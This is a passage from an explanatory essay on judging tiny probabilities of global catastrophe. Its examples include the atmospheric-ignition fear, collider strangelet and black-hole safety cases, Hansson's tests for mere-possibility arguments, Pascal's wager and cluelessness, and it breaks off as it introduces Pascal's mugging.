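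Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, and these cases exclude each other, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

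The scientists have provided only P(X | A). In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

That is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

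The same goes for a proof that X is impossible, where P(X | A) is 0 but the second term remains. This supports the move from premise 1 to premise 2 better than regularity does, because it relies on the empirical fact that experts make mistakes at some rate.

The correction only matters when the reported probability is very low. An extra 1 in 100,000 doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the scientists had overstated the danger. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any value for the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed will be higher.

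They also accept that their own argument could be flawed. If there is a 90% chance that the reported figure is right and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into three parts. To find out whether an asteroid will hit Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the *theory*. The *model* applies the theory to this asteroid, using its measured position, speed and mass, and involves choices such as whether to include the pull of other planets. The *calculations* then give the asteroid's path. The argument is sound if the theory (T) and the model (M) are accurate enough for the purpose and the calculations (C) are correct. If errors in calculation are independent of the other two, then:

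P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With a 1% chance of failure at each point, the whole argument has about a 3% chance of failing.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, physicists at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

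The failure rate of arguments is harder to estimate. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues conclude from figures like these that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

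Physicists may be more careful than this, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger problem is that most of the errors in the sample were rounding and copying mistakes, which would rarely overturn a paper's conclusion. The statistics measure how often scientific work contains a flaw, but not how often the flaw conceals a possible disaster.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the remaining risk. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if both rely on the same theory, a mistake in that theory could invalidate both.

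### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding nitrogen until it reacted too, and the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told this story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

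Teller later worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin, and they wrote up their analysis in 1946. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses, and hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. The three physicists compared the gains with the losses, and where they lacked data they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they touch. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach the temperatures at issue.

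The physicist Adrian Kent finds this analysis convincing. But in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that Konopinski and his colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way that their analysis did not cover. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. They acknowledged that their argument might be wrong, but did not estimate how likely that was.

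The famous figure came from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that he had decided to call off the bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold, while Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth as large.

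Kent could find nothing in the 1946 analysis that would yield such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Kent doubts that Buck misunderstood, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless.

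Bethe had sounded less certain just after the war. Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and thought it needed detailed examination. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In 1991, though, he said he had been completely certain it would not happen when he watched the first test.

"No chance whatever" is a reasonable summary of P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but P(X) also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed. Castle Bravo later showed that the physicists at Los Alamos could badly misjudge the energy of a bomb, so P(not-A) was well above zero. Still, a flaw in their argument would not necessarily have meant a burning atmosphere, because they had exaggerated the danger at so many points that correcting an error could easily have widened the margin of safety.

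### Strangelets

The question came up again with particle colliders. Physicists planned to smash gold nuclei together at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York State. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical small lump of matter that also contains strange quarks.

Kent lists what a disaster would require. Stable strange matter would have to exist, negatively charged strangelets would have to be able to last, and the collider would have to produce one. The strangelet would then have to survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter, and grow by fusing with nucleus after nucleus until it had consumed the Earth. It would have to be negatively charged because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet. Physicists generally find the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing.

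Wit Busza and three colleagues, whom Brookhaven had asked to review the danger from its collider, RHIC, also argued from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its surface contains plenty of iron. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets often enough, the Moon would no longer exist. The reviewers used its survival to calculate upper limits on the risk from RHIC.

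One weakness in this argument is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces flies off at great speed and may break up before it can do any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and Dar, De Rujula and Heinz noted in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that RHIC would be the first machine able to make strangelets nearly at rest. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow, and would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. They calculated from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over ten years.

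Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for flaws in both arguments. The Moon argument assumes that collisions involving iron are a good guide to collisions between gold nuclei. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold count, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit. The argument from stars fails if strangelets last long enough to destroy a planet but decay before a star can form around them. More generally, Kent argued that any limit depends on theory as well as observation, so we can't be more confident in the limit than we are in the theory.

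Ord and colleagues add that the argument from stars takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it is meant to bound.

The safety case for RHIC contained an important flaw that experts had missed. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so they would find themselves on one even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

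### Why black holes needed a further argument

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. According to general relativity, it cannot make black holes, because gravity between single particles is far too weak. But some theories add extra dimensions of space and predict that gravity is much stronger at tiny distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might make microscopic black holes.

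Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off *Hawking radiation*, but nobody has observed this radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, give a more general reason to expect the black hole to decay quickly. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law applies to a black hole made from ordinary particles. They then ask what would happen if both arguments were wrong and the black holes were stable.

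A stable black hole with an electric charge would be no threat. Cosmic rays would have made many of them, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun, yet the Earth and the Sun have survived. But we can infer little about neutral black holes from the Earth's survival. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, calls them "slippery" because they would be about a thousandth of the size of an atomic nucleus and would interact with almost nothing. One made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

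Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a black hole that passes easily through ordinary matter. The rest of the argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would burn out first. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

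A strong magnetic field around a dense star slows incoming cosmic rays, so their collisions with the star may be weaker than those in the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the lawsuits over the collider, explains that neutron stars were therefore inconclusive evidence, and that the argument relied on eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's own safety review, adopted these results. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, so the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme has already happened here about a hundred thousand times. For black holes that could pass through the Earth without stopping, however, the safety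 argument depends on dense stars.

The review was not fully independent, since Mangano was one of its five authors and four of the five worked at CERN. A separate panel of five physicists examined both documents for the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* and endorsed their conclusions. The panel noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to colliders of much higher energy.

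Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. If black holes do not evaporate, the case rests on the argument about electric charge, and if that fails too, on the argument about stars. The first two layers are not independent, however, because the process by which a black hole would lose its charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. This helps the case for safety, because black holes that don't evaporate probably stay charged, and charged ones would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun.

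### A bound is not an estimate

Dar and his colleagues described their limit of 2 in 100 million as "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and found that it allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit that Busza's group derived from the Moon, about 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and he argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. De Rujula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population.

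Dar's group certainly misread their own number. They wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of disasters over that period would be one.

But Kent stresses that 2 in 100 million is an upper bound on the risk if the argument is right, not an estimate of the risk. It therefore doesn't mean that RHIC was expected to kill 120 people. All the observations were consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which Kent says current theory implies.

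Busza's group in effect calculated their limits on the risk by assuming that collisions had produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would not be very surprising. Its survival would also be unsurprising if the risk were a million times smaller. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against risks well above the limit, but it provides almost no information about risks below it.

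This also qualifies Ord and colleagues' claim that almost any value of P(X | not-A) will be higher than the reported probability. If the reported figure is only an upper bound, the true risk may be far below it whether or not the argument is sound.

Kent suggests asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were known to equal the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, though it could still be part of a stronger case that includes theoretical arguments. To decide what bound would be reassuring, he looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of certain accidents to one in a million per year. Such an accident might kill about five people. An accident that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

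That limit is based only on people alive today. If Earth can support 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake and the limit falls to 10⁻²². Kent admits that counting future lives is controversial. He also admits that an experiment's benefits might justify a higher risk, but says nobody could then call the risk negligible.

Some people involved in the decisions at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the asteroid risk at roughly one in a billion per year, but doesn't see why one danger should excuse another. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

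No safety argument could meet Kent's standard on its own. If an argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, keeping the total risk below 10⁻¹⁵ requires P(X | not-A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed, to be below 10⁻¹¹. So besides rechecking the calculations, we would need good reason to think the disaster extremely unlikely even if the argument were flawed.

### What running the colliders has added

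RHIC's early results provided some evidence of this sort. Ellis and colleagues report that collisions between copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei. This supports the assumption about iron that Kent had questioned. The collisions produced particles in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and strangelets are very unlikely to form in such heat. LHC collisions would be at least as hot and would leave a lower density of the protons and neutrons that strangelets need, so they should be even less likely to produce them. Direct searches at RHIC found no strangelets.

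The fact that nothing has gone wrong is much weaker evidence. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 for each year of running, the chance of getting through fifteen years would be only 21%, so fifteen years without one would count against a risk that high. At 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance of getting through would be 98.5%, and at one in a million, over 99.99%. The record therefore barely helps us distinguish these two smaller risks from each other or from zero. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies here, since nobody would be around to record a sudden disaster.

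The record is even weaker evidence against slow disasters. Peskin explains that, under some versions of the theory, a black hole would take thousands of years to consume the Earth. If the LHC had made one in its first year, we might not have noticed yet. The survival of white dwarfs is still the reason to think it didn't.

### Does this prove too much?

Every safety argument might be flawed, including any argument that it is safe to drop a pencil. If a chance of error were enough to make an experiment unacceptable, it would seem to make everything unacceptable. Ord and colleagues' main answer to this objection is that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

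There is a more direct answer in their formula. Keep their reported risk of one in a billion and their 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and change only the probability of disaster if there is a flaw:

| P(X \| not-A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a billion |

In the first row, the chance of a flaw makes the risk 100,000 times higher. In the last, it makes no noticeable difference.

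P(X | not-A) is how likely you should think the disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. If someone found a mistake in a proof that dropping pencils is harmless, you would go on dropping them, because your confidence never came from the proof. Similarly, a mistake in a proof that Ng's aliens won't come would not make them any more likely to come. But if someone found a mistake in the white dwarf argument, you would have to go back to asking how sure physicists are about Hawking radiation.

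So human error supports the mere possibility argument less than it first seems to. The chance of a flaw may be well above zero, and we can estimate it from records. But we have to multiply it by P(X | not-A), and from bare possibility we learn only that this second number isn't zero. To estimate it more closely, we need to know something about the hazard, such as how it would work and how many unproved assumptions it requires.

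Ord and colleagues face this problem when they apply their method to the LHC. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed case, P(X | not-A), must be below 0.15%. They say nobody has much idea what this probability is, and that it would be "overly bold" to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument.

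But putting it above 0.15% also takes an argument, and the answer depends on what "flawed" means. If a single error anywhere in the safety case counts, then a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. But P(X | not-A) should then be low, since most errors are harmless and the other layers of the case would still stand. If the case counts as flawed only when every layer fails, P(X | not-A) is higher, but 1 in 10,000 may be much too high. Combining the chance of a flaw under the first definition with P(X | not-A) under the second exaggerates the risk.

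The published version of Kent's own paper doubled one of the probabilities he took from Busza's group. The error did not affect his argument. He corrected it in 2015, twelve years after he wrote the paper, when a reader queried the figure.

If the white dwarf argument is wrong, a black hole disaster would still require gravity to be strong at the LHC's energies, black holes not to evaporate, and some process to remove their charge. According to Giddings and Mangano, most physicists think the first somewhat unlikely and the second exceedingly improbable, if not impossible. These judgments could also be wrong, and they could be wrong together, since they all concern gravity at tiny distances, where there is no complete theory. But they are reasons for a low P(X | not-A), and Ord and colleagues do not show that they are too weak.

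They recommended further scrutiny rather than a ban. They wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to estimate the missing numbers before the LHC went ahead, and they proposed that one team of experts assess such risks while another tries to show that the danger is real. When someone has described how an experiment might destroy the world, a second opinion is worth the small effort it takes.

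## Possibilities that point the other way

Critics of the mere possibility argument can nearly always find an *opposing possibility*, which is an equally undisproved outcome that favours the opposite decision. For example, nobody can prove that a collider's results wouldn't one day help to prevent some other disaster, and giving up the collider would mean losing those results. But an opposing possibility does not always defeat the argument, which may only be used to support getting a second opinion on the collider, and that costs much less than giving it up.

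Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, proposed two tests for telling when it does. He was writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to cure cancer, and critics feared that self-replicating devices would replace the human race. Nobody knew whether anyone could build such things. Hansson gives the mere possibility argument two forms:

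- Negative: A can lead to B. B ought not to happen. So A ought not to happen.
- Positive: A can lead to B. B ought to happen. So A ought to happen.

If A is developing nanotechnology, B might be a new means of mind control in the negative form and a device that clears blocked arteries in the positive form. The argument for working on C has the positive form, because the work could lead to C's prevention.

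### When bare possibility is enough

Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes acceptable. In a variation on his revolver example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to believe that it is, but the visitor should still heed the warning.

In another example, someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry a drug to the right organ and release it there. They argue that the devices might be highly toxic and that doctors might discover this only after many years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

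The two cases differ in what people lose by heeding the warning. The visitor loses a moment's fun. If he values that at $1 and his life at $10 million, he should put the pistol down unless the chance that it is loaded is below 1 in 10 million, and someone who doesn't know the factory can hardly be that sure. If the research stops, patients could lose their health or their lives. Both this loss and the harm from the devices are only possibilities.

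### No limit to such arguments

Almost any action, or the decision not to take it, could start a quarrel that grows into a war. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that any new medical treatment could have lethal side effects that nobody predicted, and any new device could help terrorists in some unforeseen way. People can produce these arguments without limit, so the ones that come up in a debate are a small and often biased sample. If only one side has money or passionate supporters, all the possibilities may seem to point the same way.

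Hansson calls a possibility that applies to every option *background uncertainty*, and he would leave it out of most decisions. We can test whether a worry is specific to one technology by trying the same argument on others. If the argument applies equally well to them, it is no reason to single out that technology. As far as anyone can tell, a fault in the computer running a simulated universe is equally possible whatever we do, so it is background uncertainty.

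### Could the same act do as much good?

We apply Hansson's *test of alternative effects* to a negative argument by looking for a good outcome, B′, that might also follow from A. B′ defeats the argument if it is no less plausible than B and achieving it is at least as urgent as avoiding B.

For example, nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might equally lead to implants that let disabled people move and feel again. Hansson also discusses the fear that armies will attack each other with insect-sized flying robots. If such robots are possible, armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and countries that know more about each other may be less likely to go to war. The critic can answer that terrorists might use the robots for attacks, and the defender can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves this dispute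 open. He thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides examine their assumptions, such as that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

The second condition is hard to meet when B is human extinction. Avoiding extinction is more urgent than developing better medicines, so a critic needs an opposing possibility with similar stakes, such as A saving humanity from something else. People do propose such possibilities, as Naudé did in recommending faster AI development as protection against aliens.

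### Could the harm come about anyway?

To apply the *test of alternative causes*, we look for an equally bad outcome that might happen without A. If that outcome is no less plausible without A than B is with A, then B is no reason to avoid A.

Hansson's example is the "nano divide", the worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between people with and without access to it. The same could happen with any useful technology, including those that would get the money instead. Rich and poor countries already differ greatly in sanitation, food technology and medicine.

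The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Some people argued for nanotechnology because it might provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater. But biotechnology might do that instead, and nobody had a credible outline of either solution. Hansson concludes that the hope may be an argument for scientific research in general, but not for nanotechnology in particular.

The argument for working on C has the same weakness. Research on C might save humanity, but so might research on any other catastrophe that has not been proved impossible. A project aimed at C is surely more likely to prevent C than a project aimed at something else, but the same is true of a project aimed at any other catastrophe. To choose between them, we need to know which catastrophe is more likely or easier to prevent, and we cannot learn that from the fact that neither has been proved impossible.

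### The many gods

The best-known opposing possibility goes back to the seventeenth century, when the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that we have to bet either way and should bet that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three arguments in Pascal's notes. The simplest doesn't depend on how likely it is that God exists. If he does, people who bet on him gain everything and the others end in misery. If he doesn't, both groups are in the same position. So betting on God can't make you worse off and might make you much better off. The visitor with the pistol is in almost the same situation, because putting it down is almost no trouble if it is empty and saves his life if it isn't.

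Pascal imagined someone objecting that the believer might be staking too much, since a religious life involves giving things up. In his most famous argument, he replies that the reward is infinite. If the probability that God exists, *p*, is above zero and not infinitesimal, then *p* times infinity is infinite. Betting on God therefore has infinite expected value, while not doing so has finite expected value.

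The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason just as well in this way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie added the gods of the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Odin, and James Cargile proposed a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes the exact opposite of Pascal's God, a "perverse master" who punishes people for betting on him and rewards people who don't. If his rewards are infinite, *not* betting also has an infinite expected value, however unlikely he is.

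This is the test of alternative effects, with heaven as B and the master's punishment as B′. Thorstad's naming game, with its eternity of Christmas carols, works similarly.

Some defenders of the wager reply that it still favours believing in some god or other. The perverse master is a problem for that reply too, as is a possible machine that gives everyone infinite pleasure whatever they believe. George Schlesinger suggests that when several bets have infinite expected value, we should choose the most probable one. Jeff Jordan would dismiss the more outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. That may rule out Cargile's gods, but Diderot's imam can appeal to a long tradition. In any case, a defender who ranks gods by probability is no longer arguing from the mere possibility that a god exists.

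When the rewards are infinite, a critic can answer the argument with an opposing possibility even if it is less likely than the original one. With finite stakes, the difference in probability matters. Suppose a project has probability *p* of preventing human extinction and probability *q* of causing it, with 8 billion lives at stake. Its expected benefit is (*p* − *q*) × 8 billion lives. This is zero if *p* and *q* are equal, but 8,000 lives if *p* is larger by one in a million. The higher the stakes, the closer *p* and *q* must be before we can ignore both possibilities.

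### When opposing possibilities cancel

*Cluelessness*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, describes cases in which the balance is exact. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, you, she and everyone you delayed will be in slightly different places than they would have been. If any of these people conceive a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do will then be partly a result of your decision, and one of them might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

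These effects are unlikely to cancel out in reality. If each of a million independent effects is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that an action will turn out better than the alternative.

The *expected* effects do cancel. Every story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator has a matching one in which leaving her on the pavement does, and you have no reason to think either is more likely. If each story has probability *p* and the dictator would do harm *D*, the first subtracts *pD* from the expected value of helping and the second adds *pD*. That leaves only the foreseeable effects, such as the old lady getting across safely.

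This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which is that we should give equal credence to claims when our evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, it leads to the same contradiction as Alexander's 50% rule for statements about bloxors, so many philosophers reject it. Greaves thinks they go too far, because statisticians rely on something like the principle when they interpret medical trials. She thinks some restricted version must be right, even if nobody knows exactly how to state it, and that it clearly applies to the matching stories about the old lady.

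Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reason to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better, different reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts the young children it saves. But saving children also affects population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding might also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel.

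Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives examples of both kinds. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and the two possibilities cancel. The insect-sized robots are more like the bednets, because the argument that they will make attacks easier and the argument that they will improve intelligence gathering depend on different facts about armies and governments. An opposing possibility shows that the first argument is incomplete, but the two may not be equally strong.

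*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. The distinction is hard to draw. If people who see an act of kindness become kinder themselves, for example, then even helping the old lady has a systematic tendency to improve the future. If the future is important enough, that tendency could matter more than her safety, even if it is very slight.

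Complex cluelessness need not stop anyone from acting. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, having children or taking a job have the same structure, and that most people make them without feeling paralysed. She is unsure whether charitable giving is any different.

### Does "not less plausible" bring probability back?

Both of Hansson's tests require B′ to be "not less plausible" than B. This sounds like "not less probable", so the tests may seem to require probability estimates after all.

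Hansson answers this objection in a note to his paper on nanotechnology. The condition is met if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if we cannot tell which is more plausible, so we can apply the tests without ranking bare possibilities. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from bare possibility when they have better information. In one of his examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him replies that newspapers say the same about eggs, meat and milk. His friend answers that the dangers of these foods are quite uncertain, whereas smoking kills about half of smokers early. The smoker's reply fails because these foods are a less plausible cause of death than cigarettes.

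This answer works against an argument that rests only on the bare possibility of B. A critic can fairly point to the bare possibility of B′, and anyone who wants to rescue the argument has to give evidence that B is more likely. But the opposing possibility does not show that the project described above makes no difference, because being unable to tell two probabilities apart is not the same as knowing that they are equal. Suppose we know only that the project has a chance of between 0 and 1 in 1,000 of preventing extinction, and a chance in the same range of causing it. Its expected effect could be anything from 8 million lives lost to 8 million lives saved.

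Hansson concedes that if B′ is exactly as urgent as B, the test removes the objection to A but gives no reason in favour of A.

### Five steps

Hansson later made the tests part of a five-step procedure for decisions about new technology:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some of them and make others more specific.
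3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are.
5. Use *hypothetical retrospection* to look for a decision that will be defensible afterwards.

The scientific evaluation can settle some questions outright. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water, because it might convert all the ordinary water on Earth and end all life. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson points out that if they had obeyed the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments, and we might still not know that it doesn't exist.

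Biologists managed a pause better in 1974, when they voluntarily postponed some experiments with genetically modified DNA. After several months of study, participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the work resumed with safeguards. Even so, Hansson complains that, more than four decades later, some activists and ethicists still describe the technology as largely unknown and potentially disastrous.

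Hansson uses three criteria of seriousness for the fourth step. A possible danger deserves more attention if it comes from something new, if its effects have no known limits in space or time, and if it involves interfering with a complex system that has reached some kind of balance. His example is a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. He thinks it would be reasonable to keep the worm out of the wild even if scientists had answered every specific worry, because it might do harm in a way nobody had thought of. The worm meets all three criteria, while a second bridge to Denmark fails even the novelty criterion.

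Hansson also mentions an asymmetry, since releasing the worm creates much more uncertainty than not releasing it. But uncertainty alone does not count against releasing it, because the unknown effects could be good as well as bad. The case against release also depends on people's possible inability to restore an ecosystem after a major disturbance, and on experience of which disturbances ecosystems can withstand. Without such experience, Hansson says, we might as well worry that a small change to the Church of England's liturgy will cause an ecological disaster in Africa. So his criteria help us identify facts about a hazard that give us some reason to act, but they don't make bare possibility a better reason.

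The last step is for choices that remain difficult. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, recommends imagining several ways the future could go and asking, in each one, whether the decision was right given what people knew when they made it. This differs from trying to avoid regret, because someone who declines to put their savings into a risky company may regret it when the company booms but still think the decision was right. Similarly, a factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building can defend the expense even if there is never a fire. If there is one, the owner may wish they had installed sprinklers, but can still argue that a fire was unlikely and the money was needed for other things.

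Hansson's rule of thumb is to find, for each option, the imagined future in which it would be hardest to defend in hindsight. If no option is acceptable in every imagined future, we should choose the one whose worst case is least unacceptable. Extinction would leave nobody to look back, but he allows us to imagine a judge who shares our present values.

Suppose a society ignores C and C happens. If C had been one of thousands of disasters that nobody could rule out, with nothing to distinguish it, the judge could hardly blame anyone. If someone had described a plausible mechanism and nobody had spent a week checking it, the neglect would be much harder to excuse. Now suppose the society spends a tenth of its income guarding against C, and C never happens. A reasonable estimate of the danger at the time might justify the expense, just as the risk of fire justified the alarm. But if all anyone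 could have said was that C had not been proved impossible, the people who went without hospitals and schools would have good reason to complain.

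## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

Opposing possibilities do not always cancel, so C may keep a small probability that nothing offsets. Step 4 of the mere possibility argument then implies that C deserves serious effort if it would be bad enough. Expected value seems to support this, because stakes ten times larger make up for a probability ten times smaller. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, described people who followed this reasoning to its conclusion. They held that the best charities must be those that reduce the risk of sudden human extinction, because "any imaginable probability of success" would make them better than the rest.

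### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the standard counterexample in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over $5. In this notation for huge numbers, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

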